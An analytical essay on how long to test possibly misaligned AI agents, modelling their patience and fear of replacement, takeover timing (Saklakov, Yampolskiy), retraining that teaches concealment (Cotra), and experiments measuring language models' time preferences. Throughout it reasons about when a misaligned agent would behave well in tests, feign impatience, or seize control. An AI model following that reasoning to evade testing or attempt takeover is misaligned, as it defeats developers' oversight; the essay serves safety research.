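Suppose a misaligned agent can take a gain of *a* on the first day of testing. If it does, the developer catches it and never deploys it. If it behaves well for *n* days instead, the developer deploys it with probability *q*, and it then gets *B*. The later gain is worth δⁿqB to the agent today, so it waits if

δⁿqB ≥ a, or δ ≥ (a/(qB))^(1/n).

Suppose *a* is 1 and *qB* is 10. The agent then waits 10 days if its δ is at least 0.79, 50 days if it is at least 0.955, and 100 days if it is at least 0.977. This threshold and the calculations based on it are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

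The developer doesn't know δ. Suppose that δ is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 among misaligned agents. A 10-day test exposes none of them, because even the least patient will wait that long. A 50-day test exposes 77.5% and a 100-day test exposes 88.6%.

Each extra day of testing reduces the company's gain from a good release. In the running example, with a prior of 10%, suppose each working day of delay takes 1% off that gain of 100 but leaves the possible loss of 400 unchanged.

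| Length of test | Misaligned agents exposed | Value of exposing them | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0% | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 25 days | 56% | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 days | 77.5% | 31 | 36 | −5 |
| 100 days | 88.6% | 35 | 57 | −22 |

The best length is about 25 days, which is barely better than deploying without a test, even before subtracting the cost of the test itself. If a day's delay cost only 0.1%, the best length would be a little over 70 days and the net gain about 27. Long tests therefore suit a developer that has few competitors, or one that counts outsiders' losses, which would make the 400 much larger.

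To expose any agent, the company also has to commit in advance to weeks of testing, even though it will learn nothing after the first day. Every agent that prefers the small gain to waiting for deployment takes it on the first day, because the wait only gets shorter after that. After a clean first day, the company would therefore do best to deploy on the second. But an agent that foresees this expects to wait only a day, so it will behave well and the test won't expose it.

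### The agents that remain

A clean 50-day test lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 2.4%. Every misaligned agent that remains has a δ of at least 0.955. If the company surprises the agent with another 50 days of testing, it exposes none of them, because they are all willing to wait that long. It would take another 100 days to expose half of them.

The company makes much slower progress here than with an agent that misbehaves at a fixed rate, where each clean test multiplied the odds of misalignment by 0.99 no matter how many tests had come before. The share of misaligned agents that pass a long test is now roughly 11.5/n, so the company must double the test's length to halve the share. Reducing it to 1% would take about 1,150 working days, or more than four years.

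An agent with a δ of 1 values a payoff in ten years as much as one today, so lengthening the test won't expose it. If a tenth are like this, even an endless test catches at most nine-tenths of misaligned agents. To catch the rest, the company would have to change the other terms in the formula. A fully patient agent still takes the gain during the test if *a* is greater than *qB*, so the company could raise *a* by offering more during the test, lower *q* by making deployment less likely, or lower *B* by limiting the deployment so that a bad act achieves less.

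Offering more works only if the agent cares about the offer. A gain inside a simulation may be worth nothing to an agent that wants to change the real world. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the gain is real, *a* falls from 1 to 0.1, and the 50-day test exposes 56% of misaligned agents. If it thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the test exposes 35%. If it is certain that the gain is fake, it always waits. Real money or real network access would be a better temptation, but an agent that takes it can do real damage.

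### Patience and the fear of replacement

An agent may also act early because it doubts it will be around later. Let *s* be its chance of getting through each day without the developer replacing it or changing its goals. The later gain is then worth (δs)ⁿqB, so the waiting rule applies to δs instead of δ.

For an agent with a δ of 1 and a 5% daily chance of replacement, the product of δ and the daily chance of survival is 0.95, the same as for an agent with a δ of 0.95 that is certain to survive. Both take the small gain in a 50-day test, and the developer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour.

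Fear of replacement can expose misaligned agents that a longer test alone would miss. If an agent has a 2% chance of being replaced each day, for an average life of 50 working days, the 50-day test exposes 87% of misaligned agents instead of 77.5%. Even a fully patient agent then waits at most 113 days.

The online essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* applies this reasoning to an AI that hopes to seize power. If the AI waits, further training might change its goal, or its developers might apply a new alignment technique or abandon the model for a better one. The AI should therefore weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chance of success. In the notation used here, it should wait another day if δs times tomorrow's chance of success is greater than today's chance. If δs is 0.98, an AI whose chance will rise tomorrow from 10% to 11% should wait, because 0.98 × 11% is about 10.8%. An AI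 whose chance will rise from 90% to 91% should act now, because 0.98 × 91% is only about 89.2%. The essay concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker AI than people expect, and may be easier to defeat.

The essay raises several objections to its own argument. Once an AI gets high rewards by pretending to share its developers' aims, its real goal no longer affects its score, so training may have no tendency to change that goal. The essay replies that training would have no tendency to protect the goal either. A capable AI might also learn to steer its own training so that its goal survives, but that removes the urgency only if it can do this before it is able to take over. And an AI may accept a small change in its goal in exchange for becoming more capable. If it expects its successor to have much the same goals, it loses little by being replaced.

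Commenters on the essay questioned its picture of AI more broadly. One argued that an AI facing replacement would have safer options than a takeover, such as trading with people, seeking legal rights or openly arguing for its values. Another doubted that AIs will have goals fixed enough to defend. A third expected early systems to be inconsistent, with some acting too soon and others waiting when they shouldn't. Someone replied that an AI with a real chance of success would probably reason well in general, but the third commenter answered that this might not extend to how it treats its own future selves.

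That last objection matters most for testing. If agents don't follow the waiting rule closely, some patient ones will slip up early, which helps the developer. But some impatient ones will also pass by accident, so the developer can't conclude that a misaligned agent with a clean record is patient.

To separate the effects of patience and fear of replacement, a developer would need to change one and hold the other fixed. It could run the same 50-day test on two copies of an agent, promising one that its goals won't change before the deployment decision and warning the other that it may soon be retrained. If only the warned copy acts early, fear of replacement is the likely cause. If both do, the agent is either impatient or doesn't believe the promise.

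### When patience makes an agent act sooner

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches what looks like the opposite result, that more patient agents are quicker to misbehave. In his model, an agent earns a reward of *r* in each period while it runs, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can instead seize control. This costs it *C* plus one period's reward, and afterwards nobody can shut it down. Cooperating forever is worth

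r / (1 − δ(1 − p)),

and seizing control at once is worth

δr / (1 − δ) − C.

The product δ(1 − p) in the first formula plays the same role as δs. If *C* is 0, the agent seizes control when δ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% chance of shutdown. An agent with a δ of 0.99 would accept a *C* of up to 48.75 periods' reward to remove that risk. An agent with a δ of 0.9 would accept at most 3.74, even to remove a 10% chance of shutdown. An agent with a δ of 0.5 wouldn't seize control even if it had to give up only the one period's reward and its chance of shutdown were 50%.

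In the long test, the impatient agent acts first because an agent that commits the bad act loses its future, whereas in Saklakov's model the patient agent acts first because the act secures its future. To predict whether patience will delay a bad act, a developer therefore has to consider what the agent would gain from it. An agent could protect itself from shutdown by copying itself to an outside server, but not by cheating on a task for a higher score.

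Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but acknowledges in a footnote that waiting might be worthwhile if it improved the odds or lowered the cost. As an illustrative extension, suppose δ is 0.99, *C* is 0, a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, and waiting 20 periods would make success certain. With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, the agent waits if its present chance of success is below 84%. With a 10% chance of shutdown, it waits only if its present chance is below 18%. Even a patient agent may therefore attempt a takeover that is likely to fail if its risk of shutdown is high.

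His broader claim, that almost any misaligned agent has a reason to take over, is stronger than his formulas support. He bases it on theorems by Turner and colleagues, who showed that the best policy for most goals avoids shutdown. But an agent can prefer to avoid shutdown and still accept some risk of it when avoiding it would mean giving up too much reward. In one of Saklakov's own examples, an agent with a δ of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown is better off cooperating if taking over means losing five periods' worth of reward.

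Saklakov also argues that people who think the agent would gain from a takeover have a reason to shut it down first, and that an agent that expects this has more reason to strike. A developer that threatens quick replacement to expose misaligned agents could therefore provoke a strike, so the threat is useful only if the developer can contain what the agent does in response.

### An AI that waits for decades

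Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a highly advanced AI with hostile aims might be extremely patient. It would have no natural lifespan, so waiting decades might matter little to it. It could make itself useful in power grids, finance and health care until people depended on it, and by then resistance would be weak. Yampolskiy still considers a sudden takeover plausible, but thinks people usually focus on that scenario and overlook the advantage of waiting.

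The waiting rule gives a rough check on this argument. An AI needs a yearly δs of at least 0.89 to wait 20 years for a gain ten times as large, so even a fully patient AI would act sooner if it faced an 11% yearly chance of replacement. If the gain is a million times as large, a fully patient AI would accept a yearly risk of almost 50%. Yampolskiy's case is therefore strongest for an AI that could eventually control nearly everything but can do little until then.

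An AI with no lifespan can still be replaced, and developers currently replace their leading models within months. Waiting also gives people time to improve their defences and rival AIs time to act first. These reasons not to wait matter a lot for an agent awaiting its first release, but less once an AI is so embedded in essential services that nobody can easily remove it.

If Yampolskiy is right about some agents, adding a few weeks to a test won't expose them. The developer would have to rely on temptations large enough for them to be worth taking immediately, or on tests they can't distinguish from deployment.

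### What happens to agents that fail

Selection for patience can be much stronger if the company retrains the agents it catches. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a company whose AI is caught attempting a serious bad act too early, such as bypassing the company's security. The easiest response is to penalise that act and any similar ones found in the records, then train the AI on invented situations that might provoke more of them. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the bad acts the company can detect. But it would also teach the AI to avoid whatever people could later discover and punish, and the AI would still gain from seizing power too quickly and completely for anyone to punish it.

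In the waiting model, a penalty makes the early gain smaller. If it cuts *a* from 1 to 0.5, the 50-day test exposes 71% of misaligned agents instead of 77.5%. Retraining can have a larger effect on the chance that a passing agent is misaligned. If the company discards every agent that fails the 50-day test, that chance is 2.4%. If it instead retrains the failures until they pass, and half become aligned while half only learn to wait, the chance is 6.1%. If all of them only learn to wait, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test, and the only change is that the company's misaligned agents are more patient.

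With the running example's payoffs, deploying a retrained agent is better than discarding it only if retraining has at least an 80% chance of making it aligned. A second clean record isn't good evidence that the retraining worked, because the company has just trained the agent to produce one.

Cotra's argument depends on what she calls the "naive safety effort" assumption, that companies take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover. She adopts it as a starting point for discussion and doesn't claim it is true. Her conclusion wouldn't follow if a company responded to a serious failure by withdrawing the agent and investigating the cause. Penalties might also give an agent a lasting aversion to the bad act, much as people come to dislike things they were punished for as children. The agent's behaviour during training fits both this account and Cotra's.

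Cotra bases her argument on a hypothetical story and doesn't estimate how often training would produce patience instead of good intentions. The OpenAI experiment supports part of her argument, since the penalty taught a model to hide its deceptive reasoning. But that model hid its reasoning within a task, which is very different from postponing a bad act for weeks.

### Random deployment dates

A developer can also hide from the agent how long it has to wait. Chen and colleagues showed how to do this by drawing the deployment date at random, but they gave the agent no reason to prefer an early payoff to a late one. Adding a discount factor, as in the illustrative extension below, changes which agents wait.

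Let qₜ be the chance, fixed at the start, that deployment comes on date *t*. Every earlier date is a test that the agent can't tell from the real task. The misaligned agent's payoffs are as before, *R* for the bad act in deployment and −1 for a good action. If it plans to commit the bad act on date *t*, that date contributes qₜR to its expected payoff. If it waits until the next date, it risks doing good work in deployment today, and its expected payoff is −qₜ + δqₜ₊₁R. Waiting one more date is therefore better only if

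δqₜ₊₁/qₜ ≥ (R + 1)/R.

The right side is always greater than 1. If deployment is equally likely at every date, the left side is δ, which can't be greater than 1, so no agent waits, however patient it is. An agent will wait only if the developer lets the chance of deployment rise from one date to the next.

If R is 9, the right side is about 1.11. When the chance of deployment rises by 20% from each date to the next, agents with a δ above 0.926 wait until the last possible date, and the rest act on the first. If the chance doesn't rise steadily, the rule can miss cases in which an agent waits through a few unpromising dates because deployment is much more likely on a later one.

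The table compares three schedules with ten possible dates, assuming again that δ is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1. The payoffs leave out the cost of testing and delay.

| Rise in the chance of deployment per date | Misaligned agents that wait | Chance that the first date is real | Chance that the last date is real | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 10% | 10% | 86 |
| 20% | 37% | 3.9% | 19.9% | 89 |
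| 100% | All | 0.1% | 50% | 75 |

If the chance that a date is real rises by 20% from each date to the next, the company catches nearly all the impatient agents on the first date, because that date is rarely real. The patient agents behave well in four deployments out of five, so deploying them roughly breaks even. If the chance doubles from each date to the next, every misaligned agent waits for the last date and commits the bad act half the time.

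The schedule with a 20% rise takes about 1.4 days longer on average than the level schedule. At 1% a day, this delay lowers the company's expected payoff by about 1.2, so the rising schedule still does better. Both schedules do far better than the 25-day test with a known end, which had an expected payoff of about 52. But they require tests that the agent can't tell from deployment, while the 25-day test works even if the agent can tell them apart.

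The company must still commit to the date it draws. If the 20% schedule picks the first date, deploying then is worth about 69, but running one test and deploying the next day would be worth about 93 if the agents still expected the original schedule, so the company will be tempted to wait. If the first date passes without misbehavior, the company will instead be tempted to deploy on the second date rather than wait for the one it drew, because the remaining misaligned agents will all behave well until the last date. If agents learn that the company always deploys on the second date, they will all wait until then to misbehave. An outside evaluator could hold the draw and release the agent only on the chosen date, but the company would have to give up the power to overrule the evaluator.

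The developer needs less commitment if a misaligned agent would rather do good work than not be deployed. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can then give every date the same small chance *p* of being the real one, with no last date. If the agent is fully patient and *p* is low enough, it always behaves well, and the developer has no reason to depart from the plan.

Discounting limits this result. Suppose the agent gets 1 from good work in deployment and 10 from a bad act. With discounting, it behaves well only if δ(1 − *p*) is at least 0.9, which requires a δ of at least about 0.947 when *p* is 5%. An agent with a δ below 0.9 misbehaves on the first date whatever *p* is, but when *p* is 5%, the company catches it 95% of the time.

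### Agents that are copied or reset

An agent may not live through a 50-day wait as a person does, because a developer can run a thousand copies of it in one afternoon or return it to the same saved state after every test. Whether delay matters to such an agent depends on what it cares about.

Suppose the agent cares about what happens in the world, regardless of which copy brings it about. A copy that behaves well in a test then helps a later copy reach deployment, and it discounts the later copy's success by the time in between. The waiting rule therefore still applies.

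Other agents may want only reward or success in the current episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that such agents may be less likely to collude across separate actions. An agent like this effectively has a δ of 0 beyond the current episode. It won't pass up a gain to help a later copy, so even a short test may expose it. Redwood Research expects people to notice this kind of misbehaviour at first, but warns that it may never look serious enough to make them much more cautious.

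A developer also needs to know what unit of time the agent uses to discount future payoffs. If it discounts by the task and its δ is 0.99, a payoff 100 tasks away has 37% of its full weight, even if the agent finishes all 100 in an afternoon. The developer can then lengthen the test enough to reduce the payoff's weight without delaying the release. If the agent discounts by the calendar day, running 100 tasks in an afternoon doesn't reduce that weight, and the developer has to delay the release to do so. Experiments on the time preferences of current models could help settle which unit describes them better.

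Saving an agent's state can let a developer run many tests after a real delay without repeating the delay for each one. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can let an agent run for a while with its memory intact, pause it, and start many copies from that point. A company worried about what an agent does after 50 days of good behaviour could run it for 50 days once, then run hundreds of different tests on copies that remember those days.

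Resetting the agent's memory after every test has another advantage when its patience is unknown. With imperfect recall, an agent facing *N* tests behaves well in each episode with the probability *p* that maximises pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]. If deployment comes *N* days later, discounting multiplies this expression by δᴺ and fear of replacement multiplies it by sᴺ, but neither changes the best *p*. Patient and impatient agents therefore misbehave equally often, and the company can choose the number of tests without knowing δ.

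This holds if, as Chen and colleagues assume, the agent gains nothing from misbehaving in a test and sticks to the plan that was best at the start. An impatient agent that reconsidered its plan in each episode would give more weight to the chance that it was already in deployment, so it would misbehave more often and be easier to catch.

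## What experiments show about the time preferences of current models

The discount factors used so far, spread evenly from 0.8 to 1 a day, were a guess. Economists have long measured people's patience by asking them to choose between money now and money later, and researchers have begun asking language models the same questions. The models usually answer patiently, but it's much less clear whether their answers predict how long a misaligned agent would wait.

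### Fitting a discount rate

The standard way to measure time preferences is to offer a series of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A person might choose between $100 today and $101 in a year, then between $100 today and $102 in a year, and so on. If they start choosing to wait when the later amount reaches about $106, they treat $106 in a year as roughly equal to $100 now. This implies an interest rate of about 6% a year, or a yearly discount factor δ of about 0.94.

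Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a researcher has to find the interest rate that best fits many answers. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They put each question to each model 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the trials. They then compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser who applies a fixed interest rate without error, and kept the rate that gave the smallest gap. A model's reliability score is 1 minus that gap.

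In a simplified fit with invented answers, the later sum arrives in a year and ranges from $101 to $120 in $1 steps.

| Later sum | How often the model chooses to wait |
|---|---|
| $101 to $104 | 0% |
| $105 | 20% |
| $106 | 60% |
| $107 | 90% |
| $108 to $120 | 100% |

A perfectly consistent chooser who starts waiting at $106 differs from the model by 0.2 at $105, 0.4 at $106 and 0.1 at $107. These differences total 0.7, an average of 0.035 over the 20 sums. The totals are larger for choosers who start waiting at $105 (1.3) or $107 (0.9). The best fit is therefore a switch at $106, with a reliability of 1 − 0.035 = 0.965.

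With continuous compounding, a switch at $106 fits any rate between 4.9% and 5.8%, because no question offers an amount between $105 and $106. A rate of 5.4% gives a yearly δ of 0.947. If a year has 250 working days, the daily δ is about 0.9998.

### Patient answers from commercial models

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The implied rates ran from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reliability ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5, and newer models tended to score higher.

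The rates also depended on the delay, much more for some models than for others.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

In one trial out of 20, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and $5 was not worth the trouble. Fish and colleagues suggest that such risks and inconvenience could explain the higher one-month rates. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steeper over short delays than over long ones, could also explain them. That would matter for testing, because an agent that discounts this way might plan to wait but then take a small gain when it is immediately available.

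If a misaligned agent discounted its own payoffs at these rates, a longer test would be almost useless. At 11.4% a year, a payoff 50 working days away keeps about 98% of its value. In the earlier example, the later gain was ten times the early one, so a 50-day test exposed only agents that discounted the later gain by at least 90%. Discounting that steeply requires an interest rate of more than 1,150% a year, over 40 times even the 24.8% implied by Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month answers.

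### The same model with a different questionnaire

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, used smaller sums and a different format. They showed 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first choice in which it would wait.

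The models were also told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, to test how far their answers would move. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, shifted strongly in the direction they were told to. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and it tended to discount the future more when told to be future-oriented.

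Fish and colleagues tested the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o as Mazyaki and colleagues, and got a rate of 6.7% with a reliability of 0.87. A model with that rate should choose to wait at the second question, which offers 19 cents in one week or 20 cents in four. So should a model with any rate above zero and up to about 89% a year, so a small difference in patience can't explain the scatter. The format is a more likely cause, since Fish and colleagues asked for one choice at a time with reasoning, while Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number covering eight choices.

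Fish and colleagues found that adding one of 36 names for the user had no significant effect on the implied rates. Differences between the six models they tested explained 97.9% of the variation. But a user's name is a minor detail, so a developer would learn more by changing the role, the stakes or the format of the answer.

### When the answers don't look like discounting

A model can also give answers that no ordinary discount rate explains. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. The later payments ranged from $7 to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. They fitted the probability of choosing to wait as

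1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)),

where d is the delay and r is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one. Under normal discounting, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium.

Most fitted patterns did not have this shape. The fit for Qwen3-4B implied that it needed less compensation for a longer delay. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, although turning its step-by-step reasoning on or off changed how much compensation it needed.

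The choice of questions may explain part of this result. An agent with an interest rate of 5.4% would wait in all but perhaps one of the pairs that Tak and colleagues used, because the premiums for waiting were so large. If a model is that patient, its few stray answers largely determine the fitted slope. The questions are better suited to people, who often demand a large premium to wait a few weeks, than to a very patient model.

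### Looking inside a model

A developer could try to read a model's time preference from its internal activity instead of its answers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they looked for the layers that determine whether the model picks a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity, and they also copied activity from one run into another to see whether the choice changed.

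The methods for locating preference pointed to the upper half of the network, between layers 17 and 35. At layer 26, the classifier could tell short-term from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy. Adding a pattern of activity associated with long-term thinking also changed the model's choices. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse.

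The models also took a standard 27-question test used to measure people's patience. The test assumes that a reward of A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now, so a larger k means less patience. People had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were between an eighth and a third of that. A reward 50 days away is therefore worth about 61% of its immediate value to people and between 82% and 92% to the models. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

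A model with a stable preference between sooner and later rewards may still fail to account for a deadline. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and said the outcome would count only if it came by a set deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options, although its preference had been stable when they swapped the order without a deadline. Of 30 models, the only ones to choose the six-month option at least 95% of the time were leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, and the smaller Claude models, which followed a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

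Across the studies, the more capable models usually gave more coherent answers, and where a discount rate could be fitted, it tended to be low. The results conflict on whether reasoning before answering helps. Mazyaki and colleagues found that it was associated with a better response to instructions, while Tak and colleagues found odd patterns in several models that reasoned. None of the four studies covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and a developer shouldn't assume that a new model has the same patience as an old one.

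### A user's money and the agent's own goals

Fish and colleagues asked each model to choose on behalf of a user. An interest rate of about 5% is sensible financial advice, so a model could give that answer whatever its own aims and patience. Mazyaki and colleagues came a little closer to measuring models' own preferences by telling them to act as an AI agent or assistant. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini then chose patiently, but their choices may show only what they associate with that role.

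A strategic agent could also choose its answers to influence the developer. Fish and colleagues gave 15 of the models a specific interest rate to follow, and their choices matched it at least 94% of the time. This checked that the models understood the task, but it also means they could imitate almost any level of patience. A patient misaligned agent would gain by seeming impatient, because a clean test record is more reassuring if the developer thinks the agent, if misaligned, would have misbehaved early.

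The evidence doesn't yet show that reading activations would help with this problem, though an agent may be less able to disguise its internal activity than its answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied one small model making a financial choice, with no hidden goal to detect. In the same layers, they could also read how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so activity there isn't specific to time preference.

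A developer needs to compare an agent's stated preferences with the choices it makes while working on a task. None of the four studies makes that comparison for patience, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues list agentic settings as an open question. Fish and colleagues also leave open whether their interest rates apply in other contexts, but they cite Deng and colleagues (2024), who had language models bargain with each other and found signs that the models discounted delayed outcomes.

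In all four studies, the delay is only described in the prompt, so the model never has to wait. A direct experiment could give an agent a long series of tasks and let it choose between a small bonus now and a larger one several tasks later. The developer would first ask the agent which it would choose, then observe what it does. Varying the number of tasks separately from the number of days would also show whether the agent measures delay in tasks or in days.

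### Training an agent to have a known time preference

If patience is hard to measure, a developer could try to set it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until someone shuts the agent down. The agent can prefer one 10-day run to another, but it has no preference between a 10-day run and a 100-day run. It should therefore be unwilling to give anything up to delay its own shutdown.

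In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a training method on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. The agents could press a button that delayed shutdown and so lengthened the run. They played each grid several times without remembering earlier rounds, and the reward for coins shrank each time an agent repeated a run length it had already chosen. The best strategy was therefore to vary the run length at random and collect as many coins as possible whatever the length, and the agents learned to do this.

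Neutrality about the length of a run doesn't make an agent impatient. In a run of 100 days, a neutral agent can still prefer a large gain on day 90 to a small one on day 1. But neutrality could help with testing if the agent regards being held back from deployment as the end of its run. Taking a small gain in a test would then lead to a short run and behaving well to a long one, so the agent would have no preference between them and might do either. If it took the gain half the time, the chance that five independent copies would all behave well would be only about 3%. This benefit for testing is an inference from the proposal, which addresses resistance to shutdown and not the length of tests.

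Collecting coins in a grid is very different from using real tools as a language-model agent, and a capable agent might learn to act neutral in training without being neutral. Part of Thornley's case for the method is that developers can easily observe how long a run lasts, so they can reward neutrality more accurately than good values. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing to choices that fill them in. If they are right, a capable agent might train or bargain its way out of neutrality.

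Developers can also train agents to have short horizons, as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps only bring reward later. MONA instead rewards each step for its immediate result and for how much an overseer thinks it helps towards the goal. The agent can still take useful long-term steps, but only if the overseer can see their value in advance.

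In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The short-horizon method prevented this by not applying the reward for passing to the step in which the model wrote the tests.

The main drawback is that the agent may miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Short-horizon training also may not give an agent short-horizon goals. An agent that already cared about the distant future could take each approved step and wait for deployment. Developers who sell agents for long projects also have a commercial reason to reward long-term results.

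A developer could run an experiment that takes fewer resources by using the steering method of Rios-Sialer and colleagues to make a less patient copy of an agent. If the copy takes gains that the original passes up, the original may be waiting for a better opportunity. But steering might also make an aligned agent misbehave, so the developer would need to try it first on models known to be aligned.

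### From a weak measurement to a spread of δ

Suppose the coding agent in the running example answers a questionnaire as if its interest rate were 5.4% a year. The company should consider what the answer could mean if the agent is misaligned and give each possibility a weight, instead of just setting the daily δ to 0.9998. The weights and calculations below are illustrative.

The company assigns a 40% chance that the agent is as patient about its own goals as its answers suggest. It assigns another 40% chance that the answers are no guide to those goals, in which case it keeps the earlier spread of 0.8 to 1 for δ. The remaining 20% is the chance that the agent cares only about the current episode, which makes δ 0 beyond that episode. As before, the later gain is ten times the early one, and each day of delay takes 1% off the gain from a good release.

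| If the agent is misaligned | Weight | Exposed by a 1-day test | Exposed by a 25-day test | Exposed by a 50-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As patient as its answers | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| δ spread from 0.8 to 1 | 40% | 0% | 56% | 77.5% |
| Cares only about this episode | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 42% | 51% |
| Net gain after the cost of delay | | 7 | −3 | −15 |

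A company that used only the questionnaire's figure would expect no test of practical length to expose the agent, so it would skip even the one-day test. A company that ignored the questionnaire would test for about 25 days, as in the earlier example, and lose 3 on average if these weights are right. With the full spread, the best choice is a one-day test that offers the agent a tempting and believable early gain. After a clean result, the probability of misalignment is still about 8%, so the company would need other tests or limits in deployment to reduce it further.

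The company can also check how much its choice depends on the weights. A test lasting several weeks beats a one-day test only if the spread from 0.8 to 1 gets more than about 84% of the weight. But if each day of delay loses only 0.1%, the best test lasts about 45 days even with the original weights, and the net gain is about 16. A company with little to lose from delay therefore has more reason to pay for a better measurement of δ.

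Asking the agent more questions about a user's money would hardly change the weights, because a misaligned agent could give much the same answers in all three cases. Suppose it has a 90% chance of giving patient answers if it is patient and an 80% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, those answers would multiply the odds that it is patient by only 1.125, raising a 40% weight to about 43%.

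## Learning the agent's type by making it offers

Real offers are harder for an agent to answer falsely than a questionnaire, on which it can lie without losing anything. An impatient agent that wants to seem patient has to turn down money it could have today. Economists have studied such choices mainly in bargaining, where one side often doesn't know how long the other is willing to wait.

### How patience affects a bargain

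Suppose a company and a misaligned agent could both gain from an agreement. The agent would reveal its aims and any security holes it has found, and the company would pay it. They take turns proposing how to divide the gain, which is worth less to both of them with each period that passes. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that if neither side believes threats the other wouldn't carry out, the first proposer gets

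(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's.

To see why, let x be the company's share when it makes the offer and y its share when the agent does. The company offers the agent just enough that it won't wait to make its own offer, so 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y). The agent does the same for the company, so y = δ₁x. Solving for x gives the formula. The two sides agree on the first offer because both can work out what would happen if they waited.

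If the company has a discount factor δ of 0.9 and proposes first, it gets about 91% of the gain from an agent with a δ of 0.5, but only 34% from an agent with a δ of 0.95. These numbers are illustrative.

An agent may also have another way to get what it wants. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reports that such an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the agent would get by bargaining. If both sides have a δ of 0.9, the agent gets 47% when the company proposes first. An outside option worth 30% doesn't change that, but one worth 60% forces the company to offer 60%. An agent with a small chance of a successful bad act may therefore get no better terms than one with no chance.

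A deadline can affect how the gains are split more than patience does. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) works backwards from the last round, in which the proposer can demand everything. If both sides have a discount factor δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets 100% with one round, 10% with two and 91% with three. A company with a fixed release date should therefore try to be the one making the last offer.

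Real bargainers don't follow the formula exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning and a dislike of unfair offers also affected what people agreed to. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, proved that the prediction of immediate agreement still holds for bargainers who discount short delays more steeply than long ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers about a user's money seemed to fit this pattern of discounting.

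### When the company doesn't know the agent's patience

In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (1985), Rubinstein modeled a first player who doesn't know which of two time preferences the second player has. If the company is the first player and the agent is the second, the company can make an offer that both types accept, or demand more and expect only the impatient type to accept. The better choice depends on how likely the agent is to be impatient.

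*Information Collection in Bargaining* (Li, 2008) gives formulas for this equilibrium. With the discount factors above, the company should demand the larger share if there is more than about a 17% chance that the agent is impatient.

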